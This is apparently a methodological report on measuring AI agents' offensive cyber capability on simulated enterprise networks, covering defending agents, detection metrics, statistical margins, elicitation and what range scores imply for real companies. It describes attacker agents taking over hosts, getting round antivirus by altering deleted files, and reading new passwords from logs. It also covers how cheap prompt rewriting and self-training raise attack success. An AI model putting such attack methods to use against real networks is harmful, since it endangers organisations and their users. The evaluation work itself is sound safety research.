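| Detection software | Antivirus deletes a malicious file on the application server | The response stays the same if the evaluator freezes the version and turns off updates |
| Decoy services | A fake database in the data subnet reports every connection | The decoy stays the same, but a model may recognise one from a published range |
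| A second agent | A language model reads alerts, blocks addresses and changes passwords | The defence can differ each time, even against an identical attack |

Tests with human defenders are the hardest to repeat because the defenders remember earlier runs. Sperisen and colleagues warn that tests with active defenders cost much more to build and that the results depend on the defenders' skill.

Resetting the range also becomes more important. In the RAND tests, one model used progress that a different model had left on a target. A defender's leftover patches and new passwords would instead make the next attacker look worse.

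An active defender can also close the only attack path. If the defender changes the application server's password before the agent uses it, no attacker can reach the record on the example network. The evaluator can check whether a path remained by saving the defended network and running the reference attack on it.

### Defences in AgentCyberRange

Liu and colleagues use all four kinds of defence in their eight hand-built ranges. Some ranges have honeypots, decoys that record anyone who connects, or antivirus software that blocks common attack files. In one range, a monitoring program quarantines suspicious files and stops processes and connections that look malicious. Some ranges also have an agent that plays a defender and reacts to repeated failed logins and noisy scans.

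The attacking agents coped well when defenses blocked them. When antivirus software deleted a file that gave them access, they altered the file and quickly got back in. They were much worse at staying unnoticed, and repeatedly triggered honeypots and left warnings in the logs.

This may be partly because the agents were instructed to "iterate aggressively" and keep moving, and were scored on hosts taken, with no deduction for alerts. An agent told to stay hidden might have behaved differently. Liu and colleagues also did not run the same ranges with the defences switched off, so it is unclear how many hosts the defences protected.

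### Dynamic Cyber Ranges

In April 2026, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues measured an attacking agent on undefended networks, then added a defending agent to some of them and compared the results. They used two practice labs from the training company Hack The Box, eight MHBench networks, and two professional exercises from the company CYBER RANGES.

Without a defender, success ranged from 41% to 100%. Claude Opus 4.5 captured all five flags in the smaller Hack The Box lab in 77 minutes. Opus 4.6 captured 14 of 27 (52%) in the larger lab and 67 of 164 (41%) on MHBench, and it eventually took over both professional exercises. The researchers interpret these results as a sign that static ranges offer "diminishing resistance". Scores of 41% and 52% leave plenty of room for improvement, though AISI's later results on Zero Energy better support the researchers' claim.

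**Small networks.** The researchers tested three ways of placing defenders on two MHBench networks, with Opus 4.6 as the attacker and an hour per run.

| Defence | Flags lost, 6 hosts | Flags lost, 30 hosts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent protecting one host | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A separate agent on every host | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent with full rights on all hosts | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

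Protecting a single host made little difference because the attacker could use another host with the same weakness. When every host was protected, the attacker got nothing. A single defending agent with full rights was also cheap, at $2.81 on the small network and $1.31 on the large one with Opus 4.6.

These runs mainly test how well the defenders prepare the network early on. The defenders finished their first round of hardening within 15 minutes, while the attacker needed at least 22 minutes to capture a flag on an undefended network. By then the defenders had tightened the login settings and blocked most incoming connections. An evaluator could save this hardened network and reuse it as a static range.

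The defenders may also have won by breaking the company's services. Their instructions were to keep services running, but the paper describes the defence of the larger network as "rendering every server unreachable" and gives no measurements of whether ordinary users could still connect. In one of the runs with a single protected host, the defender even locked itself out. On the example network, disconnecting the website would stop the attack, but it would also stop the company's business.

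**Professional exercises.** Scenario A has about 20 hosts belonging to a technology company, and the attacker discovered 13 of them. Scenario B has about 15 hosts belonging to a healthcare provider and a government agency. Opus 4.6 was again the attacker. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model designed to run on a company's own machines.

| Scenario | Defender | Length of run | Hosts taken |
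|---|---|---|---|
| A | None, first session | 5 h 4 min | 6 of 13 |
| A | None, second session | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| A | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| A | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| B | None, several sessions | About 48 h in total | 16, including some outside the original 15 |
| B | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| B | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

In scenario A, the Opus defender changed every password in the company's directory and blocked the attacker's address. But it left the default passwords on the monitoring system, whose logs had recorded the commands that set the new passwords. The attacker read an administrator's new password in those logs and took over the directory.

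The paper reports that this defender tripled the time to compromise and reduced the number of lost hosts by 45%. Both figures compare the defended run with the more successful of the attacker's two undefended sessions. In the other undefended session, the attacker took only 6 hosts, the same number as in the defended run, although crashing workstations held it back. The tripled time is the length of the whole run, but the attacker had taken over the directory after about four and a half hours, hardly later than in the undefended session of 4 hours 11 minutes.

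In scenario B, the Opus defender removed malware left by an earlier intruder and added 17 firewall rules before the attack began. It detected the attacker's scans after 32 minutes and finished blocking the attacker's address 16 minutes later. The attacker spent six more hours trying to get around the block and never gained control of a host.

This is the paper's strongest result, but the comparison with 16 lost hosts is too favourable. The attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take those hosts, and it took only three in the first session, which lasted just over four hours. The alias2-mini run casts further doubt on the result, because the attacker took nothing even though that defender put firewall rules on its own machine and watched the wrong part of the network. Strong passwords and limits on login attempts, which were there from the start, seem to have kept the attacker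 out, and they might have done the same in the Opus run.

Each combination of scenario and defender had only one defended run. If an attacker gets in half the time, a single run will show complete containment half the time. The researchers say that such variable behaviour calls for statistical evaluation.

The defenders in these exercises had a 30-minute head start, a full description of the network, administrator passwords for every host and access to the monitoring system. A real security team also knows its network and has usually had far longer to prepare, but many companies would not let one analyst change every password and firewall rule without approval. The attacker was noisier than its instructions allowed, and the researchers acknowledge that this probably makes the defenders look better at detection than they are.

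The paper's headline result is that defenders reduced attacker success to between 0% and 55%. The 55% is apparently 6 hosts out of the 11 lost without a defender. The range excludes the MHBench runs with one protected host, where the attacker captured 60% to 70% of the flags, and the alias2-mini run in scenario A, where the defender saved no hosts.

The paper declares no competing interests, but its authors work for Alias Robotics, which publishes the agent software used in the tests, and CYBER RANGES, which sells ranges. Both companies could benefit from the conclusions that static ranges are becoming less useful and that a small on-site model can defend a network.

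### Testing defences against a fixed attacker

Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues (2026), in *COHORT*, keep the attacker fixed and vary the defence. They emulate three company networks with real firewall, router and switch software:

- The small network has one firewall and one switch.
- The medium network has two segments behind a central firewall, with two routers and two switches.
- The large network has five core routers and four floors, each with its own router, firewall and main switch, plus twelve switches for individual departments.

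A program runs one of four scripted attacks, such as data theft or ransomware, and records the share of attempted steps that succeed. Language-model agents read the record, then propose, apply and review a defence. The program then repeats the attack. If eight of ten steps succeeded before the change and six of ten succeed after it, the defence has reduced the success rate by 20 percentage points.

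A defence counts as successful if it reduces the rate by any amount and leaves two connections working, one to a machine inside the company and one to a website. Of 583 defences, 46.7% met this standard. About 12% broke at least one of the connections, which is a good reason to measure availability whenever an agent can change a network.

The agents' success rates were 48.9% on the small network, 48.5% on the medium one and 42.6% on the large one, and the differences were not statistically significant. Size may matter little here because the scripted attacks involve only a few machines on a network of any size. The kind of defence affected success far more. Tightening permissions and settings on hosts worked in 63.3% of attempts, while traffic filters on network devices worked in only 5.8%. The filters often failed because the agents had put a correct rule in the wrong place or order.

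Replaying a fixed attack makes it much easier to tell what a defence changed, but it also makes the defender's job easier because the attack cannot adapt. The most successful category of defence stopped particular accounts from running particular programs, and it worked in 82.1% of 39 attempts. A language-model agent might use another program instead, as Liu and colleagues' agents altered their files after antivirus software removed them. Frydman and colleagues say their claims do not cover adaptive attackers. Their agents also designed each defence after seeing the attack that would test it.

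### Metrics for a defended run

With a defender present, an agent can lose a host after taking it. Suppose an agent on the example network takes over the web server at minute 10. It uses the stored password to enter the application server and gains full control of it at minute 25. The defender notices at minute 30 and resets the application server at minute 40. The run ends at minute 60 with the agent still on the web server.

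| Metric | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | From the start of the attack to the defender's first correct detection | 30 minutes |
| Time to containment | From detection until the attacker controls nothing | Not achieved |
| Alerts per step | 48 alerts / 4 completed steps | 12 |
| Hosts ever taken | Web server, application server | 2 |
| Hosts held at the end | Web server | 1 |
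| Host-minutes held | 50 on the web server + 15 on the application server | 65 |

Path progress doesn't subtract later losses, so it would be 67% for this run, the same as if the defender had done nothing. Marker files have a similar problem, because a marker can stay on a host after the defender has removed the attacker. To count the hosts the agent still holds at the end, the verifier could require it to write a new random token on each one.

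A defender that detects an attack quickly can still fail by responding badly. In scenario A, alias2-mini detected the attacker after about 20 minutes and Opus 4.6 after about two hours. But alias2-mini left the old passwords in place and locked itself out of its own machine at hour four, and the attacker took 11 hosts. Average time to detection also leaves out runs in which the defender never notices anything, so it is better to report the share of attacks detected within set times, such as 30 minutes or an hour.

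Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues publish alert totals but not alerts per step. Password guessing raised 6,192 alerts in scenario A with the Opus defender, and there were 4,157 alerts during the detection phase in scenario B. These totals depend heavily on the monitoring rules, since one rule may raise an alert for each wrong password and another only for each hundred. The evaluator should also run the range without an attack to count false alarms. In a network with no simulated staff, almost any login is suspicious, so detection will look easier than it would be in a working company.

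### Does the score measure the attacker or the pair?

A score against one defender depends on both sides. In scenario A, the same attacker took 6 hosts against one defender and 11 against the other. Even the ranking of two attackers can depend on which defender they face, as in this invented example:

| End-to-end success | Defender that changes passwords often | Defender that patches software quickly |
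|---|---|---|
| Attacker that relies on stolen passwords | 10% | 60% |
| Attacker that relies on software flaws | 50% | 20% |

Both attackers average 35%, but a test with only one of these defenders would show a large gap between them.

Static ranges have a milder version of this problem. Their firewalls, permissions and patches are also a defence, and an attacker that does well against one configuration may do badly against another. But a static defence is the same for every model and other researchers can inspect it, whereas a defending agent may make a serious mistake in one run and avoid it in the next.

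Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues see an advantage in using language models on both sides, because attackers and defenders improve together and the test stays difficult. But this could hide an increase in a model's ability to attack existing defences, which is the change a laboratory most needs to know about. If a new model attacks and defends twice as well, its score against itself may not change, even though companies with last year's defences face a more capable attacker.

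To compare models, it therefore makes more sense to test every attacker against the same few defenders, with an undefended run as a baseline. The defenders should have different strengths, and the evaluator should publish each pairing's result as well as the average. Fixed defenders will eventually become too easy to beat, as static ranges do, but the evaluator can add stronger ones and keep the old ones for comparison. This works only while the old defenders remain available. Open-weight models are a safer choice because the evaluator can keep a copy, whereas a company can withdraw a model that it hosts.

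## How many ranges and runs a comparison needs

Even when every model faces the same defenders, a gap between two scores may be due to chance. On the example network, an agent may notice the password in one run and overlook it in the next. A new seed may put the password somewhere less obvious. If the evaluator sets the generator to produce four subnets instead of three, every network it generates may be harder. Repeating runs on one network averages out only the agent's inconsistency.

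In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) at NIST, the US standards institute, split the variation in test scores into a part between questions and a part within each question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of that work, compares two sets of puzzles, on both of which the tested models averaged about 83%. The models were more consistent on each question about data tables than on each logic puzzle, but varied more from one data-table question to another. Two sets of ranges with the same average score could differ in the same way.

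NIST also distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. The Last Ones, AISI's corporate range, is only one sample from the population of similar networks, no matter how many times an evaluator runs a model on it.

### Three completions in ten attempts

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten runs. A suitable margin for so few runs is the Wilson interval, the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For an observed rate p in n runs, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

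(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.3 and n = 10, the Wilson interval is (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 2% to 58%. That formula fails badly at the extremes. For ten failures in ten runs, it gives a margin of zero, which implies that success is impossible, while the Wilson interval is 0% to 28%.

A later version of Mythos Preview finished six of its ten runs. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, their counts would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time, so these counts alone are weak evidence of an improvement. Even GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 completions in 12 runs of Zero Energy are consistent with a true rate as low as 76%.

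### Why 1,148 ranges may count as 287 or fewer

Kimi K3's score of 55.7% on RangeBench comes from one run on each of 1,148 ranges, which are 287 attack chains in four versions each. A model that cannot exploit the entry weakness in one version will probably fail in the other three, so the 95% margin of error is probably wider than the 2.9 percentage points calculated by treating the runs as independent.

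*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a standard error for clustered data like this. It starts from the ordinary variance of the average and adds a term for every pair of results in the same cluster. The term is positive when both results are above the overall average or both are below it, so the margin grows when versions of a chain succeed and fail together. For clusters of four with the same correlation ρ between any two members, the variance is multiplied by 1 + 3ρ.

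| Correlation between versions of a chain | Equivalent number of independent ranges | Margin for Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,148 | 2.9 points |
| 0.5 | 459 | 4.5 points |
| 1 | 287 | 5.7 points |

On three real question benchmarks, Miller found that clustering made the standard error 1.1 to 3 times as large. Jiang and colleagues use a more cautious bound, with the 287 chains as the independent units, which gives a margin of 8.0 points.

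Even 287 overstates the number of independent chains, because the chains share vulnerabilities. Only 213 vulnerabilities fill the 861 positions, about four positions each, so a typical chain shares a vulnerability with about nine others. Miller's formula can't fully account for these overlaps because they don't divide the chains into separate clusters. A mixed-effects model, which Keller and colleagues recommend, could estimate a separate difficulty for each vulnerability. If the overlaps left the equivalent of 100 independent chains, the margin would be about 10 points.

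This problem is more severe in AgentCyberRange. GPT-5.5 compromised 31.7% of 41 target hosts, but those hosts belong to eight networks, and an agent usually has to compromise one host before it can reach the next. The margin of error would be 14 points if the 41 hosts were independent, and 32 points if there were only eight independent units. It is probably closer to 32, since the best agents compromised nearly every host in some networks and almost none in others.

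Liu and colleagues plot a band from the best to the worst of their three runs. The band is useful for seeing how much an agent's results vary between runs, but it is not a 95% interval. If the runs are independent, the band has a one-in-four chance of missing the median, because all three runs can fall on the same side of it. The band also leaves out the variation from the choice of these eight networks.

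Margins of this sort don't account for the generator's settings. RangeBench gives equal weight to four network sizes, and Kimi K3 would have scored about five points higher if all the networks had been the smallest size and about five points lower if all had been the largest. RangeBench's chains also use only five layout templates, so a claim about new layouts would rest on five examples, no matter how many chains use each template.

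### Dividing a fixed number of runs

Suppose an evaluator can afford 60 runs per model. They could run one network 60 times, 60 networks once each, or something in between. With n instances and K runs on each, the variance of the average score is

(B + W/K) / n

where B is the variance of the true success rate between instances and W is the average variance between runs on the same instance. More repeats reduce only W, while more instances reduce both.

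Miller works through a case in which true success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so that B = 1/12 and W = 1/6. The 60 runs then give these margins for the whole population of networks with the same settings:

| Instances | Runs on each | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 13 points |
| 30 | 2 | 15 points |
| 10 | 6 | 21 points |
| 1 | 60 | 58 points |

Running a new instance is better than repeating an old one if producing the new instance takes no extra resources, but it usually does. If producing an instance takes c times the resources of one run, the most efficient number of runs per instance is √(cW/B). RangeFactory needs 26 minutes of machine time per accepted range, and Kimi K3's median run took 44.6 minutes. With Miller's values for B and W, the best number is about 1.1, which supports Jiang and colleagues' choice of one run per instance. For a hand-built range such as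 Zero Energy, repeated runs are the only practical option.

However, one run per instance doesn't show whether a model always fails on a particular network or only sometimes. An evaluator could run every instance once and a random fifth of them five times, which would give a good average and a rough estimate of W.

Miller advises against setting a model's temperature (the randomness in its choice of words) to zero to get rid of W, because this changes the model's behaviour and can turn variation between runs into variation between instances. In his example, a model that chooses the right answer 60% of the time would always choose it at temperature zero, and one that chooses it 40% of the time never would, which triples B from 1/12 to 1/4. On RangeBench, Kimi K3 ran at temperature 1, the lowest its provider allowed, while the other three models ran at 0, so the ranking compares these configurations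 and not just the models.

### Giving each model the same seeds

If every model attempts networks made from the same seeds, the evaluator can compare the models network by network. If one model gets an easy network, the others do too, and much of the luck cancels out.

Here is an invented result for two models on 100 networks, with one run each:

| | Model B succeeds | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|
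| Model A succeeds | 30 | 18 |
| Model A fails | 6 | 46 |

Model A scores 48% and model B scores 36% on the same set of networks. Only the 24 networks where their results differ add to the uncertainty, so the margin of error on the 12-point gap is about 9 points, and model A is probably better. If the models had attempted different networks, the margin would be about 14 points, and the gap could easily be luck.

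*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison for the same reason, that it makes a test more powerful without more runs. Pairing helps more when the models tend to find the same networks hard. It doesn't remove the randomness within a run, because the seed fixes the network but not the model's output. Jiang and colleagues note that the companies that host the models offer no common way to fix that output.

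Jiang and colleagues' cautious bound gives a margin of 16 points for the difference between two models, so none of the gaps between neighbours in the RangeBench ranking (14.5, 5.0 and 12.7 points) is settled. A standard calculation that treats the 287 chains as independent gives margins of about 8 points even without pairing, so the two larger gaps are probably real, leaving aside the effect of shared vulnerabilities. With pairing, the 5-point gap between GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro would exceed its margin only if the two models' results had a correlation above about 0.6, and the paper doesn't report the correlation.

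The risk of finding a false difference also grows with the number of comparisons. Six models make 15 pairs, and if the models were equally good and the comparisons independent, there would be a 54% chance of at least one false difference at the usual 5% threshold. The software library *evalci* (2026) runs every pairwise comparison and adjusts for their number, so nobody can report only the most striking ones. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) instead fits one mixed-effects model to all the results, but warns that this assumes the same amount of variation in every cluster, which may be wrong.

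Before a test, an evaluator can work out how many networks it needs. Miller's formula for detecting a true difference δ 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate, is

n = 7.85 × (D + W₁/K + W₂/K) / δ²

where D is the variance, across networks, of the difference between the two models' true success rates, and W₁ and W₂ are each model's variance between runs. If success rates are again spread evenly and the two models' rates have a correlation of 0.5, D is 1/12. (Miller's own example uses 1/9, but his assumptions give 1/12, so he overstates the number of questions needed by a third.)

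| True difference | Networks needed, one run each | Networks needed, four runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 82 | 33 |
| 10 points | 328 | 131 |
| 5 points | 1,309 | 524 |

At Zero Energy's median cost of $168 for a GPT-6.2 Astra run, 328 runs would cost about $55,000 per model, not including the cost of building the other 327 networks. Small sets of expensive ranges can therefore separate models that are far apart, but not close competitors.

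### Ranges that the generator throws away

RangeFactory's validating agent, which runs on DeepSeek V4-Pro, rejects some ranges that are hard but possible, as well as impossible ones. Kimi K3, given the same attack guides, completed 12 of 150 rejected ranges, or 8% (Wilson interval 4.6% to 13.5%).

Scores on the remaining ranges therefore probably overestimate how well models would do across all the solvable ranges that the generator can make. If 8% of the 692 rejected ranges (about 55) were solvable and Kimi K3 failed all of those without the guides, its score would fall from 55.7% to 53%. But ranges that neither model solved may also be solvable. In the extreme case where all 692 were solvable and Kimi K3 failed every one, its score would be 35%.

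Selection can also shrink the lead of a strong model. Suppose a generator makes 100 solvable ranges, and only the 60 that the validator completes are accepted. A strong model would solve 50 of those 60 and 20 of the other 40, while a weak model would solve 35 and 2. The strong model leads by 25 percentage points on the accepted ranges but by 33 on all 100.

A third possible bias favours models that resemble the validator, because they may find the same attacks easy. Jiang and colleagues point out that the validator, DeepSeek V4-Pro, came third of four, so validating the ranges gave it no obvious advantage. It may still have had a small one, since it might have scored even lower on a neutral set of ranges. An evaluator could check by using two different models as validators, keeping any range that either completes, and comparing each model's scores on the ranges that only one validator completed.

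### How hard the evaluator tries

The prompt, the tools and the budget also affect the score. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten public bodies and governments, distinguishes testing how models respond to the same conditions from testing what each model is capable of. The first uses identical prompts and settings, while the second may need a different prompt for each model. In the second kind of test, the evaluator should spend similar effort on elicitation for every model, meaning work to bring out what it can do, such as rewriting the prompt or allowing more reasoning. Otherwise, extra tuning can by itself put one model ahead.

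The guidance treats tuning and reporting on the same items as one of the most serious mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using a handful of items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. Tests of agents are outside its scope, but it says that many of its practices apply to them. A generator makes it easier to keep tuning and scoring separate because it can produce new ranges for the final score. New seeds aren't enough, though, if the ranges they produce reuse the same attack chains or vulnerabilities. On RangeBench, for example, an evaluator who tuned a prompt on the small version of a chain and then reported results on the large version would be testing the prompt on a chain it had already been tuned for.

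An attacker can also improve an agent after its release. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured how much this could achieve with eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, which costs less than $36. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model, on capture-the-flag puzzles from a competition for high-school students. The attacker had no help from people or stronger models, only feedback on whether an attempt had worked, and could change five things:

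- the number of attempts
- the number of turns in each attempt
- the prompt, which the model rewrote after each failure
- the model itself, by training it on its own successful runs
- the agent's workflow, which the model redesigned and tested repeatedly

The original agent solved 58% of the test puzzles per attempt. Rewriting the prompt worked best within the budget and improved on this by more than 40%, which means a solve rate of at least 81% if the gain is relative. Training on 33 successful runs also helped, but longer training made the model's attempts more alike, so repeated attempts added less.

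Part of the gain comes from comparing one attempt at the start with several afterwards. This is fair if the attacker can retry from the same position, as with a copied file. Wei and colleagues note that many networks don't allow this, because failed logins may lock an account or alert someone. The attacker then has to improve the agent in advance, which in the experiment took more computing power and achieved less within the budget. The final test used only 36 puzzles and an older model, so the size of the gain may not carry over to enterprise networks. The experiment still shows that a score from one prompt and one budget can be well below what a modestly funded attacker could get.

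Wei and colleagues advise evaluators to increase the number of attempts and turns until scores stop rising, and to show that scores have levelled off. This can be very expensive on a long range. A cheaper alternative is to publish the success rate at several points in the runs, such as after 10, 30 and 100 million tokens, so readers can see whether it was still rising at the limit.

### Refusals and broken runs

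Counting refusals as failures measures the model as released, while excluding them estimates how well an attacker would do by asking again until the model agreed. That estimate is accurate only if the model is equally likely to refuse on easy and hard ranges. If it refuses mostly on hard ones, excluding refusals overstates its capability.

Jiang and colleagues count refusals as failures but don't report how many there were, so a reader can't check how much of the gap between two models' scores reflects skill. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 23.5% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 36.2%. If Luna had refused 35% of its runs and DeepSeek none, excluding refusals would have raised Luna's score to about the same level as DeepSeek's.

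Excluding refusals also interferes with pairing. If one model refuses on 20 of 100 networks, the evaluator should compare both models on the other 80, rather than compare one model's score on 80 with the other's on 100. The simplest approach is to publish successes, failures and refusals separately, so that readers can calculate the score with or without refusals.

Evaluators who rerun attempts after a fault in the range need to define what counts as a fault before they see the results. An agent that crashes the server it is attacking has usually failed, but an evaluator who can decide afterwards may be tempted to call the crash a fault if they favour the model.

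### What a report should state

For others to compare its scores, a report should give:

- the number of instances, distinct attack paths, vulnerabilities and runs per instance, and whether all models attempted the same instances
- the generator's version, settings and seeds, and how many ranges it rejected, with the model and help that the validator used
- the model version, provider, temperature and reasoning effort, and whether safeguards were on
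- the full prompt, starting information, tools and scaffold, and which ranges the evaluator used for tuning
- the limits on tokens, turns, time and attempts, and the share of runs that reached them
- the numbers of refusals, range faults and reruns, and how each affected the score
- the margin of error, the unit treated as independent, and the result of every run

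## What a range score says about real networks

With enough ranges and runs, an evaluator can state fairly precisely how often an agent completes networks of a certain kind. Laboratories and governments want to know whether the agent could break into a real organisation. That conclusion follows from a range score only with four further premises:

1. The agent earned its score by attacking the network, without help from a fault in the test, an outside source or an earlier run.
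2. The organisation's network has an attack path.
3. The agent can find and follow that path among real users, old systems and years of accumulated data.
4. The agent can get the starting position that the evaluator gave it, and nobody stops it on the way.

The claim that the agent could compromise some organisations is weaker than the claim that it could compromise a particular well-run company, because the premises only have to hold for a few careless organisations and not for that company. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), made this distinction after two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy. According to Help Net Security, he thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some share of British enterprise networks on their own, but he did not take the result as proof that they could reliably break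 into any hardened organisation.

### Whether the real network has a path

The designer of a range with planted weaknesses makes sure that an attack path exists, but a real company may not have one. Suppose a share q of companies have a path like the ones in the range, and the agent completes a share r of such paths. The agent would then compromise a share q × r of companies. The range measures only r. If r is 60%, the agent would compromise 18% of companies when q is 30%, but only 3% when q is 5%.

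The value of q depends partly on how quickly companies install updates. RangeBench consists entirely of published vulnerabilities, and a company that patches promptly will have fixed most of them. Generating a new network layout doesn't stop a model from reusing an attack it learned in training, because the model can use that attack wherever the vulnerable software appears. Jiang and colleagues give their agents no exploit code at any information level, so the model has to remember the attack or work it out, and the score doesn't show which it did. Remembered attacks work on real unpatched systems, but their success is poor evidence of how a model would perform against patched ones.

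Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that, in tests by the consultancy Booz Allen, models scored near the maximum on a planted flaw, but all nine frontier models scored zero on a real, unseen flaw in a large production library. One flaw is a small sample, and other results are more favorable to an attacker. On current off-the-shelf products with no planted flaw, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of easy tasks and 30% of medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tasks involve individual products, while Zero Energy is a whole network without a planted path. However, its machines lacked patches released since September 2026, so a fully updated company might have offered fewer ways in.

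Real networks often have serious weaknesses. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, had ten professionals attack a university's computer science network, with the university's permission. The university scans its systems for vulnerabilities every month and sets deadlines for fixing them. All ten still found at least one critical vulnerability that gave them administrator or system access, in about ten hours each. But in a network with thousands of hosts, a critical flaw on one host may not lead to a particular target. So q is probably much higher for an attacker who will take whatever is available than for one who wants a specific record.

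### Users, history and clutter

Zero Energy had no real users, no leftovers from older systems and no cloud service for managing identities. AISI itself calls a network without any cloud services unusual today. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of automated attack systems, concludes that multi-host benchmarks are still too small, simple and static to support claims about large enterprise networks. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2026) deliberately used a "messy" live test environment because of known concerns about synthetic ones.

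Clutter can make a network harder or easier to attack, because it adds both dead ends and attack paths. If the company in the example network had been running for ten years, the configuration file on the web server might contain four passwords, three of them out of date, and an agent would waste time trying the old ones. But a former administrator's account might still work, or someone might have left a copy of the database on an office machine. Haigh thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. It could therefore be easier to search than a typical company's network and harder to break into.

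Both effects appeared on the university network. Eight of the ten professionals found that they could control some Windows machines through a remote-console web page. ARTEMIS, a multi-agent system that Lin and colleagues built for the study, missed this because it struggles with graphical interfaces. But it broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on because its encryption was too outdated for modern browsers to load its page. A generator that installs only tidy, current software would produce neither situation.

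### Access and defenders

In April 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended enterprise systems once someone had given it access to the network. AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, because the range had no active defenders and no penalty for raising alerts.

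The Zero Energy result needs a similar qualification. According to Mathur, the router error meant that the models began from what AISI calls "assumed compromise", although they had no login credentials. A real attacker would first have to get that far, and then avoid or outpace any security team. AISI plans to test two starting positions in the next version, one outside the network and one inside, which should show how much of the difficulty lies in getting in.

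An attacker could gain the access through social engineering, for example by persuading an employee to reveal a password. Zero Energy had no employees to deceive, so it did not test whether the models could do this. There was also nobody to notice a strange login and report it.

### Expert hours

One way to connect a range to the real world is to estimate how long a human expert would need to complete it. AISI's 20-hour figure for The Last Ones is such an estimate, not a measurement.

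AISI has better evidence for its smaller tasks, but it timed experts on just over a third of them and used expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few timings for these six. The longest takes 12 hours, so the 20-hour range is longer than any task in the suite. AISI left its ranges out of its trend in task length because it had only two.

Errors in these estimates affect forecasts. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, if the human times for the longest tasks are wrong by a factor of two, the forecast date for a model to reach a given task length shifts by nearly five months.

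Even an accurate time for attacking a range would not directly predict the time needed to attack a company's network. Someone attacking a range knows that it was built to be attacked, and usually that a solution exists. Most professional tests of real networks last one to two weeks, according to Lin and colleagues. People and models also find different things hard, as the remote console and the old server show.

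A better comparison would give people and agents the same task under the same conditions, as Lin and colleagues did. Their ten professionals scored between 25.4 and 111.4 points, so the same agent could look weak or excellent depending on which professional it was compared with.

### The university test

The test gave each valid finding points for technical complexity and severity. The better of ARTEMIS's two configurations used a mixture of models and came second overall with 95.2 points. Lin and colleagues designed both ARTEMIS and the scoring system, which favours complex attacks more than ordinary practice does. That emphasis on complexity doesn't seem to explain the result, because the same configuration would have come third on complexity alone and second on severity alone.

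The test also shows how poorly a benchmark can predict performance on a live network. Three of the systems have scores on both the Cybench puzzles and the university network.

| System | Cybench | University network |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 points |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 points |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 points |

CyAgent is a simpler system with a single agent. With GPT-5, it did almost as well as ARTEMIS on the puzzles but scored less than half as many points on the network. It did better on the network with Sonnet 4 than with GPT-5, although GPT-5 did better on Cybench. Each system had only one run on the network, so the small gap between the two CyAgent runs may be due to chance.

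Incalmo's success on ranges also did not carry over to the university network. It had succeeded on nearly all the MHBench networks with Claude Sonnet 4, but with GPT-5 it stalled while mapping the university's network and found nothing. Lin and colleagues blame its rigid structure. The comparison is imperfect because the model changed, but the failure is unsurprising for a system partly tailored to its test networks.

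Lin and colleagues then gave ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities that people had found but it had missed. With enough help, it found each of them at least once. They conclude that its main difficulty was recognising where a weakness might be, rather than exploiting it. The gap between level 1 and level 2 scores on RangeBench suggests the same. An agent in a real network gets no list of weaknesses, so level 0 scores are probably a better guide to real attacks than level 2 scores.

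The university test is also limited as evidence about attacks, because participants looked for vulnerabilities and had no final target to reach. The best professionals tended to use one weakness to get further in, while ARTEMIS usually reported a weakness and moved on. Everyone started with a student account, and the IT department knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that it would normally have blocked. The models also date from 2025, so newer ones might do much better.

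### Why a score may be too low

Some features of a range make an agent look less capable than it is, most clearly short budgets such as RangeBench's one-hour limit. AISI limits its smaller tasks to 2.5 million tokens partly because, without the limit, the best models succeed too often for it to calculate a task length for them.

Most ranges also test one agent at a time. ARTEMIS ran up to eight subordinate agents at once and scored nearly three times as many points on the university network as CyAgent did with the same model. It also took notes and summarised its progress, so parallel work may explain only part of the difference.

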